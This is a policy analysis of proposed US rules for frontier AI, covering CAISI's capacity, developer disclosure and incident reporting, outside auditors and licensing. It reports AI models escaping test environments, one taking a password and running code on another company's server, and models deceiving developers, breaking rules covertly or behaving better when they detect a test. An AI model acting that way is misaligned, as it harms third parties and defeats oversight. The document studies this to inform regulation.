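| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
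| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying |

The dates make the promises easier to check, since reporters can ask each company on January 1 for the name of its auditor. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still be waiting for a report a year later. The board meeting is only an aim, and a company can set its own internal standards low.

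The agreement sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. To treat a broken promise as deception, the FTC would have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them. The administration could also apply informal pressure, as it did in June. That might work, but officials would again decide the consequences with no published rule to limit them.

### CAISI's staff, budget and agreements

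Informal oversight also depends on people who can test models. CAISI had roughly 30 staff in July and had received about $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser, who says this is about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Even so, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

A small staff can do useful work if developers cooperate, but it has little capacity to run several large reviews at once. Thirty people working full-time for 30 days could provide about 5,000 hours. Anthropic said that government testers, outside organizations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its release. If CAISI had to repeat that work alone, one model could occupy much of its staff for a month. At the spring's pace of six new models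 in three months, an average of two would be under a 30-day review at any time.

The NSA can do some of the cyber testing, but it can help much less with biological weapons or loss of control, which the June order does not direct it to assess. A larger CAISI would therefore be most valuable for the risks the order leaves out.

CAISI also lacks independence, because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. In June the Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic, helped decide whether the company's fixes were good enough, and then lifted the controls. CAISI's researchers may have been fair, but Anthropic could not appeal to anyone independent within the process. Rasser argues that Congress should give the center's leaders fixed terms, protect its funding, and require it to put its findings in writing.

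The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. It would also let the center pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. The proposed sum therefore looks adequate for testing, though the draft would also have CAISI license and oversee private auditors. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately each year, and it could provide much less.

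## Disclosure by AI developers and by the government

Under the voluntary system, developers choose what to tell the government, and the government chooses what to tell everyone else. Disclosure laws would make some of this sharing mandatory. Information can flow from developers to the public and the government, and from the government to the public and Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require a good deal of disclosure from developers but much less from the government.

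The details here come from the July text, not Lori Trahan's November revision.

| Document | Who must provide it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Within a year of enactment, with a review every year after that | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | On or before the release of a new model | The public, with redactions |
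| Registration statement | Large frontier developers | Every year | The Commerce Department, which publishes a list of companies |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | The Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months | The Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in |

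### What developers would publish

A safety framework would have to state the developer's risk thresholds, which are the capability levels at which the developer thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also explain how the developer tests models against those thresholds and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. Under the U.S. House bill, a developer that didn't comply with its published policy would be breaking federal law.

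The company could still change the policy, and would have 30 days to publish its reasons for any material change. Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, could relax a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 2 that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons on July 1. Congress could prevent this by requiring the explanation before the change takes effect.

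A transparency report covers a single model. It lists the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and the role outsiders played in those assessments. A developer that knowingly included a false statement would violate the act, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

The report only has to include assessments that the developer carried out under its safety framework, and companies in the lowest tier do not need a framework. Such a company could therefore meet the requirement with a report that listed the languages its model supports and contained nothing about catastrophic risk.

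Developers that release a model confidentially for security reasons, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected organizations, could also delay publishing the report until they release the model more widely, which might never happen. They would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department immediately.

Companies could redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger their safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction and give the department an unredacted copy. For reports by licensed auditors, the bill limits redactions to what is reasonably necessary and lets officials challenge excessive ones. The bill applies neither rule to frameworks and transparency reports, the documents most people would read.

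### What developers would tell the government

To register, a large developer would have to name its owners, its offices and the people responsible for answering official questions. The bill would forbid unregistered companies from developing or operating frontier models. This differs from licensing because officials would have no grounds for rejecting a complete registration statement. The penalty for failing to register would be only $10,000 a day.

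For incident reporting, the bill defines a critical safety incident as any of four events: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, a catastrophic risk causes harm, the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only one of these requires that someone was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, interprets "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, gave this interpretation some support when she cited the escape of OpenAI's models in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office.

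But the bill does not define loss of control. On a broad reading, a developer running thousands of agents might have to report every small escape, and officials would have to review all the reports. On a narrow reading, a company could decide it had never lost control because its staff eventually shut the agents down. A definition based on what the model reached, such as the open internet or another company's computers, would avoid both problems.

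### A hypothetical escape at Larkspur

Suppose Larkspur is testing an unreleased model. At 10 a.m. on Monday, an engineer notices unexplained traffic leaving the test environment. By 4 p.m. on Tuesday, the logs show that the model obtained a password and ran its own code on another company's server.

The 72-hour period begins when Larkspur has enough facts for "a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Monday's traffic could have had an innocent cause, so the period probably begins at 4 p.m. on Tuesday and ends at 4 p.m. on Friday. If the server controlled hospital equipment and patients were in imminent danger, Larkspur would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The period would begin later for a company that was slow to read its logs, so the rule gives careless developers more time than careful ones.

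The report would include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Commerce Department could require more information by regulation.

These provisions don't require Larkspur to tell the company whose server its model entered. OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible for the July attack, and the FRONTIER Act would have allowed the same delay. The omission is serious because the victim has to find out what the intruder took and fix the vulnerability.

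The bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so Larkspur could be fined at most $30 million for filing its report 30 days late. That is 10% of Larkspur's average annual revenue of $300 million, but it would be only 0.6% for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion. A court could impose less.

The penalty would therefore deter small developers more than large ones. A company that expected a new model to earn $300 million in its first month might risk a $30 million fine rather than report an incident that could delay the release. It would also risk a court order and a scandal, which may worry its executives more than the fine. The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem by allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models, which would be up to $150 million for the company with $5 billion in revenue.

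### California's first year under SB 53

California's SB 53 has required similar disclosures since January 2026, so it is the best available test of the approach. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025. The system cards that large developers publish with new models already contain much of what the law requires in a transparency report, so the law mostly made existing practice mandatory.

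The first public dispute came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework, which is evidence that disclosure helps. But the dispute also revealed a weakness in the approach, because developers write the promises that the state enforces and can benefit from wording them vaguely.

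A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by having the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for frameworks.

Much less is public about incidents. Developers report them confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and public-records law does not cover the reports, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. The state must publish anonymized summaries each year starting in 2027, according to ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53*. Until then, outsiders have little way to know how many incidents developers have reported.

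The number of reported incidents may well be small, because California's definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a frontier model but had not yet used it, the developer would probably have no duty to tell the state, although this would be the best time to act. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft.

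*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, because disclosure can produce evidence for better rules later. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build more capacity to evaluate models, and develop a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

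The report also leaves some basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports, which is a good reason not to expect a federal system to work well in its first year. Its writers know the subject well, but some also have a stake in it. One has since joined Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, and another Anthropic.

### Models kept for internal use

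A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a company could use its best model for years to write software and conduct AI research without publishing anything about it. The models behind the Hugging Face attack and the recent cryptographic findings were all unreleased.

Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors." The consumer group Public Knowledge also wants binding rules for models still in development, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Lori Trahan's office.

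California requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same rule, except that the Commerce Department would have to agree to a different schedule. METR's measure of AI capability, the time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, so if a developer chose to report once a year, the models it was using by the next report could have time horizons about ten times as long as that of the model it had last described.

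The federal summaries would be confidential, and only large developers would have to submit them. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would be exempt, although this kind of developer is the most likely to keep its best model in-house. Congress could correct this by basing the internal-use rule on development spending alone.

There is a reasonable case for keeping these summaries from the public. If competitors knew what an unreleased model could do, they could see where the company's research is heading, and foreign spies would know what to steal. But Congress could require developers to publish a much shorter notice, for example that they are using a model internally that exceeds one of their own risk thresholds. The public would then know that such a model exists without learning how it works.

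### Whistleblower protection

Incident reporting depends on the developer's honesty, because officials cannot ask about an unreported incident they have never heard of. The developer's employees may be the only other people who know about it. Staff at OpenAI, for example, reportedly raised concerns months before the Hugging Face attack.

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, threatening to take away equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, but a report that a model is dangerous does not necessarily allege fraud.

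SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state, to federal authorities or to a manager. It also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. But these protections apply only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered that model weights had been stolen would have to rely on more general laws.

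The federal draft of June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act dropped them in July. Any member of the public, including an employee, could still confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, so ARI slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. But the department would not have to read these reports, although it must read those filed by developers, and the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who made one.

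A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025, and Obernolte backed a House version. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to waive these rights.

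Employers could object that disgruntled staff might leak secrets and call it whistleblowing. Protecting reports to the government and to managers, but not to the press, would answer most of this concern. Obernolte has supported whistleblower protection before, so his and Trahan's bill could probably include it without losing its Republican sponsors. This protection would also make the other disclosure duties easier to enforce, because a company would be less likely to hide an incident that any of its engineers could safely report.

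### What the government discloses

The government now knows a good deal about frontier models but publishes little of it. It keeps the benchmark and framework for its reviews secret, and the Commerce Department did not publish its June letter to Anthropic. The public knows the letter's contents mainly from Anthropic, lawyers and journalists.

The government used to be more open about its test results. In late 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, published reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it and its British counterpart had run before the models' release. CAISI has since published detailed evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, but the public learns about its tests of American models mostly from their developers, who have little reason to publicize the worst results.

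Secrecy has advantages. A public report that a model can break into a certain kind of equipment would alert criminals before owners could repair it. For this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of the cryptographic weaknesses they found. Publishing the government's test methods would also show foreign intelligence services what American officials can and cannot detect.

Confidentiality may also produce better reports from developers. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential accounts of near misses from pilots, who would probably write fewer and less candid ones if their names were made public. AI engineers may behave the same way. This argument is strongest for small mistakes that nobody else would hear about, and weaker for a break-in at another company, because the victim usually has its own evidence.

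Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether officials are right. In June, nobody without a security clearance could settle the dispute over how dangerous Fable 5 was. Secrecy can also make the public more alarmed. Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems spread widely because there was no official account of the test to compare it with.

The government could avoid much of this by keeping its methods secret while publishing which models it tested, which kinds of risk it examined, and broadly what it found. The 2024 reports disclosed more than this about models that were then among the best in the world, and caused no publicly known harm. Today's models are more dangerous, which justifies leaving out more technical detail, but not withholding everything.

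The FRONTIER Act would require the government to disclose some of its own decisions. If the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, four congressional committees would receive a copy and the reasons for it within three days. They would also receive a report every six months on the use of this power. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and any decision to withdraw an order, but not provisional orders, which can last up to 45 days. If a provisional order simply expired, the public might never see an official explanation, though the developer could comment publicly, as Anthropic did in June.

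The yearly report to Congress on safety incidents would be less useful. The first would be due by January 1, 2028, and would contain only anonymous, combined figures. Few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had a major incident, and officials might remove most of the detail to prevent this. The bill also does not require CAISI or the NSA to publish anything about their own tests.

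An independent investigation would tell the public more. A bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up to investigate major breaches, is a useful precedent. In a 2024 report, the board blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service on avoidable errors by the company. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A board established by statute, with fixed terms for its members, would be harder to disband.

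### Objections to disclosure rules

Developers worry that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The redaction rules would address most of this concern for published documents, but the government would still hold the unredacted copies, and hackers have stolen sensitive files from federal agencies. The bill would limit access to incident reports and internal-use summaries to officials who need them. It expressly exempts auditors' reports, but not incident reports, from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). However, FOIA's existing exemption for confidential business information would probably protect much of the content of incident reports.

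At least one large developer seems to think the risk is acceptable. In June, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state frontier AI laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI was already complying with California's law, so it had a good idea of how burdensome the disclosures would be.

A constitutional challenge could do more damage. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the government can require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more skeptical of laws that make a company express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and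 handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it considered these judgments controversial.

A developer could argue that catastrophic risk from AI is just as controversial, citing President Trump's "hoax" post. The government could reply that frameworks and transparency reports describe the developer's own product and tests. The developer also sets its own risk thresholds and would be free to write that it considers the danger remote.

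xAI has already tried a similar argument. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, the California law on summaries of training data, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. That is encouraging for disclosure rules but does not settle the question, since a list of data sources is more plainly factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

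A free speech challenge would be weakest against incident reports. Airlines, drug companies and banks have long had to report problems to regulators confidentially, and courts rarely treat this as a threat to free speech. If judges struck down the requirement to publish frameworks, Congress could probably still require companies to send the same information to the government, but outsiders could no longer use it to catch a developer breaking its promises, as the Midas Project tried to do.

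Other critics say disclosure alone changes too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough." ARI also objects that the FRONTIER Act would leave the initial decision to release a dangerous model to the company that profits from it.

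Disclosure alone can change how companies behave. In 1986 Congress required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, and made the figures public, but did not cap the releases. Reported releases fell by almost half over roughly the next decade, though other regulations and changes in how factories counted explain part of the drop. Local newspapers could rank the worst polluters, and executives disliked appearing on the lists.

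AI disclosures would be harder to use in this way because AI risk has no common unit, whereas factories report their releases in pounds. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so comparing two frameworks can show which company promises more, but not which has the safer model.

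## Outside auditors and government testing

In a safety framework, a developer describes its own precautions, and outsiders mostly have to trust the description. Most of the newer bills would have someone from outside the company check, but they differ on whether that should be a private auditor or a government employee, and on what that person should examine.

### Compliance, adequacy and the model itself

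Suppose Larkspur's framework requires that, before each release, ten biologists spend two weeks trying to get dangerous help from the new model. A compliance auditor would check whether ten biologists did this. A verifier of adequacy would assess whether two weeks was enough to reveal the danger, and whether Larkspur responded properly to what the biologists found. A tester would ignore the framework and question the model directly.

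Larkspur could pass one of these checks and fail another, for example by following a weak policy exactly. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that it answers the question. Judging whether the policy is adequate is more like working through the essay's arguments. By the same analogy, testing the model would be like giving the student an exam.

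The February dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether the company had followed its own framework. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have settled that question, but not whether the framework was adequate.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of auditor

The July bill would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have relevant competence but does not need a license. It can have access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents on site without taking notes.

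The auditor reports any material departures from the framework, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the bill also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, a departure could lead to a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill is inconsistent about who may read the full report. One passage gives the Commerce Department only the redacted version, while another requires developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

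Very large frontier developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer would again choose the IVO and presumably pay it. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally.

Under the U.S. House bill, an IVO has better access than a compliance auditor. The developer may impose only narrowly tailored confidentiality rules on the IVO, which must disclose any material limit on its access. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the department at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings before officials see them.

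The bill does not expressly require an IVO to test any model. Applicants for a license propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the department decides whether these are good enough. Unless the department's rules require testing, one IVO might test models heavily while another relies mainly on documents and interviews.

Suppose Larkspur has grown into a very large developer, and on March 1 its IVO reports that thieves could probably steal its model's weights. Larkspur has until March 15 to describe what it will do. The IVO then has a week to say whether the plan is adequate, and by March 31 Larkspur must send the department a report that includes the IVO's opinion.

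If the IVO concludes that the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can consider an emergency order. Much less happens if the danger is serious but not imminent. The bill's section on IVOs sets fines for failing to retain one, denying it access, or misleading the department, but not for leaving a weakness unrepaired. Larkspur would meet its duty to answer even if it replied on March 15 that it planned to do nothing.

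The department might close this gap by regulation, because the bill directs it to define "circumstances mandating corrective action." But that phrase could refer to developers or to the IVOs themselves. Congress could settle this by requiring developers either to carry out an IVO's recommendations or to convince the department that the recommendations are unnecessary.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

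An IVO judges a model by the bill's benchmark, which requires the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk and is very hard to apply.

Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits a year, and its worst plausible accident would kill 10,000 people. The Transportation Department values preventing one death at a little over $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, the deaths would amount to a loss of about $130 billion, so the model would pass if the yearly chance of the accident was below about 15%. One IVO could put the chance at 5% and approve the developer's safeguards while another put it at 20% and rejected them, and no existing test could show which estimate was right.

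The arithmetic also gives odd results. This model would pass even with a one-in-ten yearly chance of causing 10,000 deaths, though few people would accept that risk in return for $20 billion. If the worst outcome is instead the death of everyone on Earth, the model passes only if the yearly chance is below about one in five million, and nobody can demonstrate a probability that small for a system they do not fully understand.

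The bill also does not specify what to compare the model with. A model slightly better than a competitor's adds few benefits, but it may also add little risk if criminals can already use the competitor's. Customers and shareholders get much of the benefit, but the risk falls on everyone, including people who never agreed to it.

There is still a case for the benchmark, since an IVO that demanded zero risk would have to reject every useful model, and the Food and Drug Administration has long weighed benefits against risks when approving drugs. But AI developers can't measure the risk of catastrophe by running trials, as drug companies can for the many side effects that are common enough to count. IVOs will probably compare a developer's safeguards with good industry practice instead, because that is easier to defend than an invented probability.

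### Proposals for government testers

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before companies could deploy them, publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

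A broad coalition asked the Senate for something close to this in September. In its letter, ARI (2026) joined groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in asking Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The groups also asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

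Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would put the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do classified research on nuclear weapons, in charge of testing advanced AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

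But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not require a model to pass the tests before release. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if its results were alarming. The tests would give the department better evidence about dangerous models, which it would use to advise Congress on permanent rules.

| Proposal | Who chooses and pays the checker | Access | Standard | If the developer falls short |
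|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Records, staff and systems, under the developer's security rules | The developer's own framework | Publication of the findings; possible fines |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommended fixes; referral to the Secretary if the danger is imminent |
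| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Evaluators work inside the company | Standards set by the government | The Secretary can block release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Code, training data and weights on request | None | A report, but no ban if the developer has cooperated |

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on IVOs but would also require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, so an unfavorable assessment would presumably matter much more than under the FRONTIER Act. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that binding every company would require legislation (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

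Anthropic's leaked draft is weaker. Its evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, it could wait until the end to tell the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the IVO reaches its conclusion.

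### Auditors who depend on their clients

King considers competition among IVOs a strength, because no developer would want one that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a thorough assessment is likely to take longer and cost more than a superficial one, so competition could also favor lenient IVOs. The July bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department and does not itself stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with an easier one.

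Financial auditing shows how much this can matter. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning $52 million a year from the company, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. Still, auditors had signed off without enough evidence in about 46% of the audits the board examined in 2023, although the board deliberately selects many risky audits.

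In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The complaint about records is fair. The bill requires very large developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not require developers to record their safety decisions as they make them, so an auditor arriving months later could find little evidence of those decisions.

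An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests a remedy. For about half the factories in the study, economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The economists made these changes together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. Congress could adopt the whole arrangement by having the Commerce Department assign IVOs and pay them from fees on developers.

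Supporters of the July bill can reply that IVOs would face more supervision than Enron's auditors did. The department could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

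The threat of revocation is the best of these protections, because an IVO could lose its whole business by approving a dangerous model but would lose only one client by offending a developer. However, the department may not discover the mistake until after a disaster. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Such broad protection removes another reason for IVOs to be careful, although few firms would do the work without any.

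Government evaluators do not depend on developers for business, but they answer to politicians. An administration might press them to be lenient because it worries about China, or harsh because it dislikes a particular company. King proposes that CAISI supply test methods that both government and industry respect, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. This would limit the damage from political pressure on any one office, though it would not protect CAISI's leaders from dismissal.

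### Too few qualified people

Few organizations can assess a frontier model well. Most are small, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. CAISI has only about 30 staff. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by December 31, so they may already be competing for the same people.

The July bill allows for the shortage by not requiring anyone to retain an IVO until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. If the department took the full 180 days to write its licensing rules, the requirement would begin at least 18 months after enactment, about when most of the SAFE draft would take effect. It would never begin if no suitable organization applied. But one IVO with room for a single client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. Congress could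 avoid this by making the deadline depend on whether licensed IVOs had enough capacity for all the companies.

A shortage of IVOs would also weaken the threat of revocation. If there were only two or three, officials might hesitate to close one because that could leave a developer with no verifier.

King expects the new market to attract insurance veterans, experts from AI safety institutes around the world, and engineers who have left the major AI companies. The engineers may know the most, but many own shares in their former employers, and the bill requires IVOs to be independent from the AI industry. They could sell their shares, though some would still have friends at the company or hope to return.

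Because only a handful of developers are very large, one government team may use scarce experts better than several competing audit firms would. Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would take 60 people, twice CAISI's current staff but very few for the federal government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. However, private firms can match the AI industry's salaries more easily than the government can, and the July bill lets IVOs subcontract specialized work, such as testing for biological weapons, to outside experts.

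### Models that recognize a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterward, but frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research described a training method that reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced misbehavior. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

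In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no flagrant misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results without much more work.

An independent verification organization (IVO) in Apollo's position could describe the limitation in its report, but it would still have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If models had to pass testing before release, officials would have to either hold back a model that had not misbehaved or approve it on evidence they did not trust.

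Compliance audits largely avoid the problem because they examine people and records. Evaluators inside a company can reduce it by studying how a model behaves in everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They can also look inside the model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognizing a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders would need deep access to repeat this kind of work. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill expressly provides access to the weights, but the FRONTIER Act uses the more general term "systems," which a developer might try to interpret narrowly.

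Testers can also miss things. Despite the testing of Fable 5 before its release, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of its safeguards within two days. Passing a test does not prove that a model has no weaknesses.

### Tests that go out of date

Tests also stop being informative as models improve, because once every new model gets nearly full marks, evaluators can no longer use the score to tell a dangerous model from a safer one. Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 had reached this point on the company's existing cybersecurity tests. Two months later it announced Mythos, whose hacking skills those tests could not have measured properly.

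Models could improve a lot in the six months between two IVO reports, and the July bill partly allows for this. IVOs must explain how their methods will keep up, and they lose their licenses if the methods become obsolete. If an IVO decides that new capabilities have undermined an earlier finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days.

King considers this flexibility the bill's greatest virtue because Congress would not have to amend the law whenever a test became outdated. Jacobs says the SAFE draft is also "built to adapt as the technology changes." But changing a binding federal standard usually takes a draft rule, a public comment period and a final rule, so private verifiers could probably update their tests faster. The drawback is that two IVOs might hold similar models to different standards.

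### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

A yearly compliance audit would probably have found OpenAI's containment failure only after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An IVO's ongoing monitoring might have caught it sooner, but only if the IVO was watching the evaluation itself rather than waiting for its next report.

An evaluator inside OpenAI with access to the company's alerts would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, because the first warning came about six weeks earlier. That person would also have needed the authority to stop tests, not just deployment. The SAFE draft's tests come before deployment, but this attack happened during a test. Government evaluators who ran their own tests of hacking skills would face the same danger, so they would need containment at least as secure as what they required of developers.

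## Licensing, emergency orders and liability

Outside testers who find a dangerous model can do little unless someone has the power to stop it. Congress could require developers to get a license before releasing a model, let officials halt a model that looks dangerous, or make developers pay for the harm their models cause. These approaches differ most when a model's danger is uncertain. Licensing keeps the model off the market until officials approve it, while an emergency power leaves it available until officials act. Liability alone leaves it available even after someone is hurt, and the victim has to prove that the model caused the harm.

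### Approval before release

Licensing was an early proposal in this debate. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2024) that would have required a new Commerce Department office to review frontier models before deployment. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

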